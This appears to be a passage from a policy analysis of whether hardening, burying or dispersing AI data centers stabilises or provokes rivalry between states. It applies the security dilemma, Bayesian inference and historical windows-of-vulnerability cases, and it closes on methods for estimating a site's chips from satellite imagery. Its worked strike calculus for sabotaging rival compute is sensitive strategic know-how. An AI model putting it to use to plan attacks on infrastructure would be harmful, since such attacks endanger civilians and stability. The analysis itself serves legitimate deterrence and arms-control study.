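The four cases are harder to use because governments can't see which column they are in. The same campus might process customers' queries in the afternoon and train a frontier model at night. Its owner could also intend only ordinary use today and change its mind after a crisis or an election. Nuclear planners had a similar difficulty with accurate missiles in hardened silos, which could survive an attack or be used to launch one.

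A possible compromise is to protect only part of a country's compute. Suppose a country has 10 gigawatts of AI data centers. It needs 2 gigawatts for essential services and cyber defense, and a bid for dominance would take another 5. If 2 gigawatts would survive an attack, a rival could stop the bid but not paralyze the country. If 8 gigawatts would survive, the rival could no longer stop the bid either.

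| Compute that would survive | Essential services continue | A bid for dominance continues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigawatt | No | No |
| 2 gigawatts | Yes | No |
| 8 gigawatts | Yes | Yes |

This compromise would give Mazarr an AI sector that no attack could wholly disable, while keeping the largest projects exposed, as MAIM's supporters want. It also suits how companies operate, because they can serve finished models from many small sites but usually prefer large clusters for training.

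The gap between the 2 gigawatts that are protected and the 5 needed for a bid for dominance might not last. If better methods halved the compute needed every year, the protected 2 gigawatts would be enough after about 16 months. The requirement could also rise, since dominance may depend on staying ahead of a rival that keeps adding chips. With new training methods, sites built for serving models can generate much of the practice material that models now learn from, so many small protected sites might together amount to a protected training project.

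Inspection could help more than a fixed limit. Hendrycks and Khoja warn most strongly about a race that is both secret and heavily hardened, and a protected campus open to inspectors would worry a rival less. But inspectors might learn where the cooling plant and network links were, which would make an attack easier. In the strike condition, inspection still reduces the temptation to attack if it lowers q by a larger factor than it raises s, for example by halving the rival's fear while less than doubling its chance of success.

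Vaynman and Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggest another way to separate the two purposes. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would make military AI easy to distinguish from civilian AI, for example through separate hardware or watermarks that others can verify. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid exclusion from valuable markets. If governments put their military AI on separate machines, they could protect commercial campuses without arousing as much suspicion. But a commercial model powerful enough to give one state dominance would still threaten others, even if it were labeled civilian.

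### Whether a ban could work

A ban on fortification needs a definition, and most measures that help a data center survive an attack also have ordinary uses.

| Measure | How a treaty could define it | What a rival could check |
|---|---|---|
| Deep burial | By depth and electrical power | Large new excavations, but less easily old mines and tunnels |
| Air defenses | By type and distance from the site | Large launchers and radars, but not every small system |
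| Backup power and spares | By quantity, with no natural limit | Little without entering the site |
| Dispersal | By the share of compute at one site | Large campuses, but less easily the division of work among them |
| Cybersecurity | No workable definition | Almost nothing without exposing the weaknesses |

Burial is the most promising candidate for a treaty limit. A treaty might forbid data centers above 100 megawatts under more than five meters of rock or concrete. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where inspectors would have to see both military and economic secrets. A rule on burial depth would partly avoid this problem because inspectors would not need to know which model was running inside.

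Air defenses would be harder to regulate because a battery that protects a campus in Virginia might also protect the Pentagon. The ABM Treaty had a similar problem. It forbade giving ordinary air-defense missiles the ability to stop long-range nuclear missiles, and the two governments argued for years about which systems this ruled out.

Even a clear rule about a large object can lead to a long dispute. In 1983 the United States discovered a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, far from the border areas where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed early-warning radars. Monitoring worked in the sense that the United States found the radar before it was in use, but the Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space and admitted the violation only in 1989. A six-year dispute would be much less tolerable if a protected AI project could become decisive within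 one or two years.

A ban on cybersecurity would be foolish and impossible to verify. To show that it was complying, a company would have to prove that foreign hackers could still get in, which would help criminals as well as governments. A government could verify a ban on dispersal by checking that a rival's campuses were large and few, but it would have to persuade companies on both sides to ignore cheaper power elsewhere.

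The parts of a ban that governments could check would therefore not keep AI projects vulnerable. If China and the United States agreed not to bury their largest campuses, each could still spread its compute over ten ordinary sites. The agreement might prevent some alarming construction projects, but it would not preserve MAIM's threat for long.

### Who would accept exposure after 2026

The Gulf strikes made it harder to win support for an agreement not to protect data centers. An American or Emirati official would have to justify that promise to companies that had seen drones disable two of Amazon's three zones in the UAE. The UAE is already considering underground and blast-resistant facilities, and it has no reason to stop just because the United States and China want to keep each other vulnerable. American companies with campuses in the Gulf would probably support building them.

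Bush's reason for deciding in 2001 to leave the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defenses, points to the same difficulty. A treaty can require two powers to remain open to attack by each other, but a defense that one of them builds against a third country may also work against its treaty partner. Data center defenses would cause this problem immediately, because a third country has already attacked data centers.

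A narrower agreement might avoid some of this by allowing screens, generators and defenses against drones while restricting deep burial and large missile-defense batteries. A militia would then have trouble damaging a campus, but a great power could still destroy it. Hendrycks and Khoja leave room for this compromise, since they advise states to avoid hardening that could look like a drastic escalation rather than to refuse all fortification.

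The United States and China would still judge such an agreement differently. The United States has much more compute at its largest sites, so it would leave more valuable targets exposed. Chinese leaders might welcome that, but they would have fewer large sites to fall back on if the United States attacked first. Each government would care more about keeping the other's campuses vulnerable than about leaving its own vulnerable. The same was true of missile defenses in 1972, but the governments involved did not have to explain to a private company why its $47 billion campus should stay vulnerable.

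## Hardening read as preparation for a race

A company that hardens a $47 billion campus may only want to avoid losses like Amazon's in the Gulf, but a foreign government may conclude that the company is preparing a bid for dominance and expects someone to try to stop it. This is a form of the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make other states less safe, or appear to.

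### Jervis's two variables

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) argues that states rarely have ways to protect themselves that are as harmless as a householder's window bars, which alarm only burglars. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy that could do this could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, whatever British leaders intended.

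The severity of the dilemma depends on two variables. The first is whether attack or defense has the advantage, which Jervis divides into questions of money and timing. If a dollar spent on defense offsets more than a dollar spent on attacking forces, states can probably avoid an arms race. If a state does better with its existing forces by absorbing an attack than by striking first, a crisis is less likely to turn into a war.

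The second variable is whether other states can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. If they can, a state can protect itself without threatening anyone, and its choice of weapons is evidence of its plans.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Others cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones | Doubly dangerous. Europe before 1914 came close to this. | The dilemma remains, but rivals may all be able to feel safe. Most periods of history fit here. |
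| Others can tell them apart | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. An example would be two powers that rely on missile submarines after submarines have become easy to find. | Doubly stable. Europe in the early 1900s would have fitted here if its leaders had understood their weapons. |

Beliefs can matter as much as the weapons themselves. European leaders in 1914 thought that whoever attacked first would win quickly, but trenches and machine guns gave the defense an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thinks that if they had known this, they would have hurried to their own trenches. He also argues that ignorance can help, because the 1950s would have been more dangerous if leaders had understood how much their vulnerable bombers rewarded a first strike.

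### Where AI compute belongs

Jervis was writing about armies and territory, so his terms need adapting to compute. Attack has the advantage if disabling a rival's project is easier than protecting one's own. Defensive measures are distinguishable if an outsider can tell whether they protect ordinary computing or a bid for dominance.

By these definitions, today's frontier campuses belong in the top left cell. A few missiles can damage a campus that costs many times as much. These campuses both train frontier models and serve customers, and a generator keeps both running.

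An open military attack on an American or Chinese campus is a partial exception, because the victim would still have its nuclear weapons. Jervis treats mutual nuclear deterrence as equivalent to a defensive advantage, since attacking makes no sense if the attacker will be destroyed in turn. Open attacks between nuclear powers therefore fit better in the top right cell, while covert sabotage stays in the top left because it might not provoke nuclear retaliation.

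One could also argue that compute belongs in the bottom row. Hardening a data center doesn't make a first strike easier, which is Jervis's reason for classifying the hardening of missile sites as purely defensive. But a rival would worry mainly about the work done inside. Jervis points out that Hitler built a line of forts just as France did. In 1936 the German foreign minister said that once Germany had fortified its western border and France could no longer march in, the countries of Central Europe would begin to rethink their foreign policies. The forts could not move, but they left Germany freer to threaten its other neighbors. A hardened campus could give its owner similar freedom if the AI inside helped produce decisive weapons.

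Hardening and dispersal can move compute from the left column to the right by making attacks less likely to succeed. That alone would be an improvement, because states in the top right cell can take more time to react when they are unsure about a rival. Moving to the bottom row would also require some way for outsiders to recognize protection that supports only ordinary use.

### Hardening as evidence of intent

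Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a state hardened its AI project after other states had begun to escalate, and refused transparency and negotiation, those states would have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". They do not claim that hardening alone would confirm such intentions.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, offers a way to test the claim. Evidence supports a belief more strongly the more likely it would be if the belief were true than if it were false.

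Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival seeks dominance. It also thinks that a state seeking dominance would harden its campuses 90% of the time and an ordinary operator 30% of the time. Out of 100 such rivals, 20 would seek dominance, and 18 of those would harden. Of the other 80, 24 would harden. If the government sees a rival harden, its estimate that the rival seeks dominance therefore rises from 20% to 18 in 42, or about 43%.

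If drone attacks instead lead 80% of ordinary operators to harden, there are 64 harmless cases and 18 dangerous ones, so the belief rises only to 22%. The Gulf strikes probably had a similar effect, at least for drone defenses, because they gave every operator a good commercial reason to build them.

Leaving a campus exposed also becomes less reassuring. Before the drone attacks, a government that saw no hardening would lower its estimate of the chance that the operator was preparing for a race to about 3%. After the attacks, it would lower that estimate only to 11%, because so few operators would leave their campuses unprotected, whether or not they were preparing for a race.

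In the strike condition, a potential attacker's belief that its rival seeks dominance raises q, the probability of harm, while the rival's hardening lowers s, the chance that an attack succeeds. If q rises in proportion to that belief, hardening that raises the belief from 20% to 43% has to cut s by more than 53% to make an attack less attractive. If the belief rises only to 22%, a cut of about 9% is enough. The same drone screens could therefore make an attack more attractive in a quiet decade, when they raise the belief a lot, and less attractive after a wave of drone attacks, when they barely change it.

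In the scenario Hendrycks and Khoja describe, hardening is weaker evidence that a rival seeks dominance, because the rival hardens after other states have escalated, perhaps by sabotaging its training runs. Almost any state would improve its defenses after that, so its refusal to be transparent becomes the stronger evidence. Suppose a state seeking dominance would refuse inspections 80% of the time, and an ordinary state would refuse 40% of the time because it had trade secrets to protect. If 80% of ordinary states harden, hardening and refusal together raise the probability that the state seeks dominance to 36%. But an ordinary state that had just suffered sabotage might also be more reluctant to admit inspectors. If it would refuse 60% of the time, the probability rises only to 27%.

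"Ample confirmation" would require much stronger evidence. To go from 20% to 90% confidence that a rival seeks dominance, a government would have to see behavior 36 times as likely from a state seeking dominance as from an ordinary one. Fortified walls and one refused inspection would not be enough, but a long record of rejected offers might eventually be, particularly if the rival had turned down inspections that would have kept its secrets safe.

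### Which measures would alarm a rival

Some kinds of hardening reveal much more than others. The table starts from the same 20% belief and uses invented but plausible chances.

| Measure | Chance a state seeking dominance adopts it | Chance an ordinary operator adopts it | Belief after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra sites demanded by insurers | 60% | 70% | 18% |
| Backup power | 95% | 90% | 21% |
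| Drone defenses | 90% | 75% | 23% |
| Military guards | 70% | 30% | 37% |
| Secrecy about purpose | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Burial | 30% | 5% | 60% |

Backup power is almost no evidence of preparation for a race, because most data centers have it. Microsoft designed its Atlanta campus to run AI chips without backup generators, so an analyst might notice if it added them, but a bad winter for the local grid would explain the change just as well.

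Redundancy could even be slightly reassuring, because a government in a hurry would rather use the spare chips for training. A commercial operator would probably agree to keep spare capacity in another region if an insurer that had paid for losses in the Gulf insisted on it.

Drone defenses are easy to explain wherever drones are a known danger, but their range also matters. Jervis notes that air defenses look defensive because they wait for the enemy to come to them, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defenses that covered the battlefield. A long-range missile battery protecting a campus might also support an invasion, whereas nets over cooling equipment couldn't.

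Burying chips is more alarming because it is slow and expensive and doesn't increase the revenue they generate. Jervis observes that governments worry more about new transport links that have no commercial value, since only military reasons can explain them. In 1906 Britain dismissed a Russian complaint about British activity in part of Persia, replying that the area mattered to Russia only if Russia wanted to attack India's frontier or put pressure on Britain.

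Location can provide an innocent explanation for hardening, though. The UAE's interest in underground facilities is easy to understand after the drone strikes. If 30% of ordinary operators in the Gulf would bury a campus, observers could infer nothing about motive from burial there. A buried campus in Nevada or Inner Mongolia would be harder to explain.

Military guards suggest that a government values a site, but governments also guard ports and power stations. A little secrecy is also ambiguous, because companies often hide which customers use a data center. A site of several hundred megawatts with no known customers or stated purpose would be much stranger.

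Hendrycks and colleagues describe a project that would combine several of these signs. They say the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, suggested a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. In their account, the government would send AI chips to a compound in the American desert, staff it with top researchers and openly aim for a strategic monopoly. They expect satellites to find the compound easily and China to respond with hostile countermeasures. The declared aim would cause far more alarm than the desert location, since many ordinary data centers are also planned for rural areas.

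The amount of protection matters as well as the type. In January 1939 Mussolini told the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that Hitler was arming for defense. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more arms. A rival might ask a similar question about a country that protected four times as much compute as its hospitals, banks and cyber defenses needed.

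Jervis warns that such inferences are especially likely to go wrong because states underestimate how much they menace others. In the Bayesian example, a government making this error would set the values in the middle column of the table too low. American officials who saw their own sabotage plans as purely defensive might see no innocent reason for China to harden a campus. Chinese officials could make the same mistake about American hardening.

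### Signals that a builder could afford

The political scientist Charles Glaser distinguishes states that want security from "greedy" states that want to expand for reasons other than security. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, notes that the usual advice is to deter greedy states. For the United States, that would mean strengthening its military advantages, showing resolve and weakening its adversaries economically. Against a state that only wants security, the same policy creates a security dilemma. If China hardened its campuses because it feared American sabotage, more American preparations for sabotage would give it a reason to harden them further.

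A government therefore needs to know which kind of state it faces. Glaser, in *Rational Theory of International Politics*, treats what a state knows about its adversary's motives as the most important information affecting its strategy. The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied how a state that wants only security can reveal its motives. It has to send a signal that a greedy state would be unwilling to imitate. Kydd concluded that reassurance is possible when trustworthy states will take greater risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones.

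A campus owner might try to earn a rival's trust by leasing half its chips to foreign customers on ten-year contracts. An ordinary operator would keep earning money but lose some flexibility, a loss of 2 on an illustrative scale. A government seeking dominance would lose half the compute it wanted for training, a loss of 15. If being trusted is worth 10 to each, only the ordinary operator will sign, so the rival can tell them apart. But if being trusted is worth 20, perhaps because it would prevent an attack on the whole project, both will sign and the rival will learn nothing from the contracts.

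The leases would also be less binding than they look. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that an American superintelligence project might obtain its chips through the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. A government with that power could take back the leased capacity in an emergency. The customers would probably notice at once, so the leases could still provide warning.

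*Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, an article in *International Security*, points out more generally that a state must often make itself more vulnerable to aggressors to demonstrate its motives. An American company could show its good faith by leaving a campus without drone defenses, but after 2026 its insurers and shareholders would be unlikely to let it. Leaving the campus above ground is a much smaller sacrifice, but it reveals less, because a government in a hurry would also avoid years of digging. In the table's example, seeing that a campus has not been buried lowers the belief only from 20% to 16%.

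An operator sacrifices least when it signals its intentions by giving up secrecy or flexibility rather than protection. It could publish a site's main customers and power use, employ civilian guards, and put its strongest defenses around the sites that run essential services. A company with an ordinary business would lose little by doing this, while a secret military project would have to maintain an elaborate pretense. A country can also publish these facts first, whatever the other side does, without leaving itself open to attack.

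Governments could help by saying in advance which measures they regard as ordinary. If Washington announced that it would draw no conclusions from drone screens and generators at Chinese sites, Beijing would have less reason to worry about how the United States would interpret them. The announcement would be more believable if American officials stopped objecting when China installed them.

Signals will not persuade everyone. *Price of Peace* (2020), a study of how people respond to costly signals, found that those who most needed reassurance were the least likely to change their minds, and that the signals drove opinions further apart. A Chinese official who already trusted the United States might welcome a list of customers, while a suspicious colleague might dismiss it as a cover story. Laboratory games based on Kydd's theory also suggest that signaling eases the security dilemma without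 removing it, and that low initial trust makes cooperation much harder even between players who mean well.

### Politics and concrete

Governments may learn less from buildings than this argument suggests. They also have speeches, intercepted messages, alliances and years of past behavior to judge by, and most of these reveal more than how heavily a building is fortified. Between 1985 and 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev released dissidents and relaxed limits on Jewish emigration. Western governments came to trust Soviet intentions more, although neither step removed a missile. The French and German forts of the 1930s also support this objection, because they served similar military purposes but politics made the German ones threatening.

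AI companies have given plenty of political evidence of their aims. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". A Chinese analyst would learn more about the purpose of American data center campuses from that sentence than from a satellite photograph of a generator. There is no well-known case of an American or Chinese official citing the protection of a particular data center as proof of hostile intent. The forecast that China would react badly to a desert compound comes from Americans, and it rests mainly on the project's declared goal.

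The objection is largely right, but construction still affects what a government believes. Political relations determine its initial estimate of the chance that another country is seeking dominance, and hardening then raises that estimate. If a state seeking dominance is three times as likely to harden its facilities as one that isn't, seeing hardening raises a 5% estimate for a friendly country to 14%, and a 60% estimate for a bitter rival to 82%. The United States and China are therefore more likely to misread each other's construction when their relations are already bad.

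An underground campus that took six to ten years to build would probably open under a different American president from the one who approved it. Even if Chinese leaders believed the original assurances, they might still worry about who would control the finished campus.

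## Windows of vulnerability while protection is being built

While workers dug that underground campus, its owner would keep training models above ground. A rival that had been content to watch would now know roughly when it would lose the ability to bomb the project. That could give the rival a reason to attack before the protection was finished, even though the finished protection would calm both governments.

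A window of vulnerability is a period in which an attacker can still hit a target successfully but soon won't be able to. In *Causes of War* (1999), Stephen Van Evera dates this use of "window" to the 1970s. He calls such a period a window of opportunity for the attacker, and reserves "window of vulnerability" for a state that expects its own defenses to weaken. A government can face both at once if, for example, it can cripple a rival's AI today but expects that AI to overpower it in ten years.

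### Attacks on unfinished defenses

Governments have often attacked before a rival finished improving its forces. Frederick the Great went to war in 1756 partly to interrupt Austria's preparations for a war of revenge. In 1866, the fact that Austria had not finished reforming its army helped persuade Bismarck to fight, and in 1870 Prussia's chief of staff wanted war before French reforms took effect. Israel attacked Egypt in 1956 partly because a large purchase of Czech arms would soon make Egypt much stronger. According to Van Evera, windows, real or imagined, arguably contributed to nine major wars since 1756.

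Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941 comes closest to an attack on unfinished defenses. The United States expected to finish strengthening its forces in the Philippines in early 1942, and new American ships would soon end Japan's brief naval superiority in the Pacific. An American oil embargo had also left Japan with two years of fuel at most. Japan's leaders thought their chances would only get worse, so they attacked a country with about ten times Japan's industrial power before its buildup was far enough along to prevent an attack.

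Preventive war is only one of the dangers Van Evera describes. A government that expects to decline may take bigger risks in diplomacy, since a war now seems less bad than a war later. It also distrusts agreements that it won't be strong enough to enforce, which was B's problem in the earlier bargaining example. Finally, it rushes decisions. On October 30, 1941, two Japanese cabinet members asked for one more day to think before deciding on war. Prime Minister Tojo insisted on a decision within two days, "even if we have to meet all night". The top policy group apparently never seriously discussed whether Japan could win.

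### Windows that states let pass

In *Windows of Opportunity*, Richard Ned Lebow (1984) asked whether states attack when the military balance temporarily favors them, and doubted that a favorable balance explains much by itself. Germany had an exceptional chance in 1905, when France's ally Russia was losing a war to Japan, but it did not attack France. Lebow was mainly concerned with states that had a temporary advantage, so his doubts apply less to a government that fears for its survival.

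Van Evera's list of wars cannot establish whether windows of vulnerability make war more likely, because it leaves out the windows that closed without war. Van Evera says that checking whether wars are more common when windows are larger would take a massive effort. He instead examines how leaders behaved in three cases: Japan in 1941 and Nazi Germany, which went to war, and the United States in the early 1950s, which did not.

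The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949 but needed years to build a force that could devastate the United States. The military historian Gian Gentile writes that after the Second World War it became common in American planning to consider striking first if an enemy seemed to threaten a strategic air attack. Leaders were often cryptic about this because it went against the ideal of never attacking first. But in August 1950 Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly called for a war to secure peace, and the Truman administration disowned the remark.

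Van Evera relies on *A "Wasting Asset"*, a study by the historian Marc Trachtenberg, for the years that followed. American defense spending rose from $13.1 billion in 1950 to $46.6 billion in 1954, and policy became bolder as the new forces arrived. In 1950 and 1951, American plans did not include even a military probe if the Soviets cut the land routes to West Berlin. From 1952, the plans included probes in that case and general war if the Soviets attacked the city. In September 1953, President Eisenhower wondered in a message to his secretary of state whether "our duty to future generations did not require us to initiate war" at the best available moment.

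Eisenhower did not start a preventive war, and Van Evera gives several reasons. American officials expected such a war to be costly and unpopular with their allies, and Soviet policy had softened after Stalin's death. They also expected American superiority to fade into parity, not inferiority. Van Evera concludes that a window of this size can lead a state to risk war but not to start it. By this reasoning, a government that expected a protected AI rival only to catch up would be in something like Eisenhower's position, while one that expected the rival to dominate it would be closer to Japan's.

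In the late 1970s, many Americans feared that their own country was in danger. The Soviet Union had deployed about 300 very large missiles, each able to carry up to ten warheads. Paul Nitze and other critics of American policy warned that by the early 1980s a fraction of the Soviet force could destroy about 90% of American land-based missiles. They expected this window of vulnerability to stay open until the United States could protect a new missile, the MX. President Carter planned to do this by moving 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters in Utah and Nevada.

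The United States never built the shelters. President Reagan, who had warned of the window of vulnerability during his campaign, canceled the plan in 1981. Two years later, a commission led by Brent Scowcroft advised putting the new missiles in existing silos. It argued that planners should consider the silos together with bombers and submarines.

The strike condition suggests why no attack came. Soviet missiles might have had a good chance of destroying the silos (a high *s*), although nobody could rehearse an attack on a thousand of them at once. People who raised the alarm focused on that chance and gave too little weight to everything else. The silos held only about a quarter of American strategic warheads, and submarines held about half, so success would have removed a small share of the danger (a low *r*). The cost (C) would have been enormous, because some two thousand nuclear explosions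 on American soil could have killed millions of people and invited retaliation. The Soviet government also had no dispute with the United States that was worth the risk.

In his lecture notes *Military Power and the Causes of War*, Van Evera says that windows are often perceived but rarely real. He quotes Bismarck's remark that to wage preventive war is usually to "commit suicide from fear of death". But a mistaken belief in a window can be as dangerous as a correct one. If a rival believed that a badly designed bunker would protect a project completely, it would feel as much pressure to strike before the bunker was finished as it would if the design were sound.

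### What an attacker gains by waiting

A government that would gain from attacking a campus today might still prefer to wait, because it could learn that the danger is smaller than it feared. Suppose that in the earlier example (s = 0.8, r = 0.3, D = 100 and C = 10), the government thinks there is an 80% chance that *q*, the probability of harm, is 0.6 and a 20% chance that it is 0.1.

If *q* is 0.6, a strike is worth 14.4 − 10 = 4.4. If *q* is 0.1, it is worth 2.4 − 10 = −7.6. Striking now is worth 0.8 × 4.4 − 0.2 × 7.6 = 2.0. If the attacker can learn *q* before striking, and the campus is still exposed then, it will strike only if *q* is 0.6. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 4.4, or about 3.5, so the attacker waits. Waiting is worth about 1.5 more than striking now because it avoids a strike when *q* is 0.1.

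Now suppose the owner is hardening the campus, and *s* will have fallen to 0.2 by the time the attacker learns the truth. A strike would then be worth 3.6 − 10 = −6.4 even if *q* were 0.6, so the attacker would never launch it. Waiting is therefore worth 0, and the attacker strikes now because that is worth 2.0.

| Chance of success after waiting | Value of striking now | Value of waiting | Choice |
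|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (no hardening) | 2.0 | 3.5 | Wait |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 2.1 | Wait |
| 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.6 | Strike now |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 0 | Strike now |

Modest hardening is enough to change the decision. The attacker stops waiting if it expects *s* to fall below about 0.69.

The example assumes that waiting itself does not lower the attacker's payoff, that the danger does not arrive in the meantime, and that the attacker will eventually learn the truth. If waiting lowered its payoff by more than about 1.5, for example because it had to keep aircraft on alert, the attacker would strike now even if nobody hardened anything. It would do the same if there were more than a 43% chance that the project would pass beyond its reach before it learned the truth. If it expected to learn nothing, waiting would give it no advantage, even without hardening.

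The deadline that hardening creates matters only to a government that already finds an attack worthwhile and is holding off in the hope of learning more. In this example, that is a government at least 63% sure that *q* is 0.6. If a government thought the two values of *q* equally likely, striking now would be worth −1.6, and it would hold back however fast the hardening went.

But the start of construction may push a government past that point. If it sees the hardening as preparation for a race, its confidence might rise from 50% to 80% just as it learns that its chance to attack is disappearing.

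### Deadlines in AI

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the mere pursuit of a breakthrough could tempt rivals to act before their window closes. Several events could close it, and they would leave rivals very different amounts of time to act.

Burial would produce the longest window, possibly six to ten years, with most of the benefit arriving at the end, because the working campus would remain as exposed as before until the owner moved its training underground. Dispersal adds protection gradually. Each new site can take a couple of years to build and makes a decisive attack a little harder once it is running. But a project that needs most of its compute gains little from its first extra site, so even dispersal may leave a long period in which everyone can see that protection is coming before the owner has it.

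Chips are replaced so quickly that the window may reopen. Suppose a new bunker could hold all the chips a project used for training. If the project doubled its compute every seven months, the recent pace at the largest site, and put its additional chips elsewhere, the bunker would hold only a quarter of its compute 14 months later. The owner would get less protection for its money. A rival that expected another opportunity would also have less reason to strike now. But a later opportunity would be useless to a rival that expected the first protected generation of chips to produce the decisive model.

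A decisive training run could create a window of vulnerability lasting weeks, even if nothing is being built. A strike might remove 30% of the danger before the run ends, but only 5% once the finished weights have been copied to many sites. At that point, even an attacker sure that *q* was 0.6 would gain nothing by striking. Copying the weights frequently during the run would reduce the pressure to strike before it ends.

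Short deadlines also leave little time to find a better idea. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, most of President Kennedy's advisers at first found the case for an air attack compelling. According to Van Evera, they did not develop the plan for a naval quarantine until the fourth day, and they took another week to see the promise of the American pledge not to invade Cuba that ended the crisis. On that timeline, leaders who learned of a decisive training run two days before it finished would have to decide whether to attack before either idea appeared.

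The leading state can face a deadline too. If it already has AGI, it may fear that a rival will soon be able to build and protect its own. Burdette and Demelash judged that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own AGI monopoly than to prevent a rival's, which suggests that the period when a lagging state's defenses are half-built could be especially dangerous. The leader would be declining in Van Evera's sense while still ahead, as the United States was in the early 1950s.

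Two rival states can both believe that waiting will weaken their position. In the two years before they went to war in 1756, Britain and France each thought power was shifting to the other, and both became more willing to fight. Similarly, China might fear that the United States was close to superintelligence, while the United States feared that it was about to lose its lead. Each would then think it had to act before the other finished building.

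RAND, quoted by Clark, advises spreading data centers out, hardening them and building spares, so that losing a few sites would not stop work on AGI. This would make attacks less attractive once the data centers were running. RAND also writes that leaders might gamble on an attack if they expected a rival's AI to leave them at its mercy and thought they could prevent this without a general war. It is hard to believe that an open attack on the United States or China would not lead to a general war, so sabotage is probably the greater temptation during most of these windows.

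### Ways to narrow the window

A quick, modest improvement can be safer than a large one that takes years. Suppose the owner brings in mobile air defenses within days and cuts *s* from 0.8 to 0.65 before a rival can react. Striking then has a slightly negative value for the attacker in the example, whose average estimate of *q* is 0.5. The owner could start the slower work while these temporary defenses are in place. But a more frightened rival might still attack, and air defense batteries moved to a computing campus cannot defend cities or air bases.

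Gradual protection gives a rival time to learn what the project is for. If *s* falls by 0.05 a year and the rival expects to find out within a year, waiting is worth 2.8, so it waits. If it expects to need three years, waiting is worth 1.4, so it strikes now. The absolute pace of construction therefore matters less than its pace relative to the rival's learning. But at this pace the owner would remain exposed for about five years to a rival that became certain that *q* was 0.6.

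Protecting compute quietly avoids setting a deadline that a rival knows about, but the best-known success of such secrecy is a bad precedent. Van Evera describes how Hitler professed peace while Germany rearmed, when Britain and France together still outspent it. Goebbels later said that Germany had got "through the danger zone" by keeping its opponents guessing. A government that discovered a rival's hidden bunker would therefore have reason to suspect the rival's intentions, and if the bunker were nearly complete, the government would have little time to ask questions.

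In 1950 and 1951, the United States armed openly but avoided provoking a war before its forces were ready. Secretary of State Dean Acheson opposed a general advance into North Korea in February 1951 for this reason. An AI power could also build openly and avoid threats or new demands until its protection was finished. But its rivals might expect the restraint to end at that point, as American restraint did after the buildup.

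If both sides protected their compute at the same time, neither would become safe before the other. Each would still face a deadline, because it would still lose its chance to stop the other. But protecting both could reduce the harm each expects, because a country whose own project will survive has a better chance of catching up. In the example, cutting D from 100 to 80 makes striking now worth −0.4, so the attacker holds back even though hardening is on the way. This requires the attacker to believe, while it is still exposed, that its own compute will be protected.

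Agreeing on the steps would be difficult. Van Evera thinks agreements come easily during a power shift only if they freeze the two sides' relative strength, and American and Chinese sites differ greatly in size. The side that could build faster would have to wait for the other and stay exposed in the meantime, perhaps to third countries as well. The mutual restraint that Mazarr proposes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* would be most useful during these years, but a frightened government would also find it hardest to trust then.

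Governments could protect ordinary services first. If hospitals, banks and cyber defenses moved to protected sites while the largest training campuses stayed as they were, a rival worried about a bid for dominance would face no deadline for attacking. But the most valuable compute would stay exposed longest. An attack on a training campus would also disrupt fewer civilian services, so it might seem less likely to provoke a war. If that lowered C from 10 to 8, an attack would be worthwhile at a *q* of 0.33 instead of 0.42.

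Advance notice would give a rival more time to respond to a window it might otherwise discover late. If an owner announced its plans two years before they would affect *s*, and the attacker expected to learn within one year whether the project was dangerous, waiting would still be worth 3.5. The two governments could use the time to discuss inspections or change the plans. But the rival's military planners would also know when the plans would take effect. A government already convinced that the project was dangerous would have no reason to wait for more information, and could spend the two years preparing its attack.

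## What satellites and power data reveal, and to what effect

A rival can learn about a campus before its owner announces any plans, because anyone can buy a recent, detailed satellite picture of it, which costs hundreds to several thousand dollars. The picture could help an officer plan an attack, but it could also reassure an official who had feared a much larger project. Which effect is stronger depends on how much outsiders can learn from such evidence without guessing.

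### From photographs to chips

Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI data centers. Its analysts usually learn of a site from news reports, company statements or other databases, and then look for it in satellite images. For example, after reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. They recognized the site because its buildings resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

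A very large building is probably a data center if it has cooling units around it, rows of backup generators and its own electrical substation. A building with only trucks and loading bays is more likely to be a warehouse. Local permits often also list the number of planned buildings and the capacity of the generators.

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a site's cooling equipment roughly indicates how much power it can use. Analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and measure their fans. They then estimate cooling capacity using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The cooling water flow listed in a permit implied almost exactly the same figure.

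The last step is to divide the power available for computing by the power each chip needs, including its share of the surrounding equipment. If a chip draws 1.2 kilowatts and the surrounding equipment adds 74%, a site with 100 megawatts of IT power can run about 48,000 chips.

Analysts usually have to infer which chips a data center uses from its owner's purchases, and a wrong guess can greatly distort their estimate of its computing power. By Epoch AI's estimates, Colossus 2 gets about 2.5 times as much computing from each megawatt as Huawei's Horinger site, which uses Chinese chips. If Horinger secretly held chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, it would have about 200,000 H100 equivalents instead of 81,000, and would look the same from above.

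### Coverage and error

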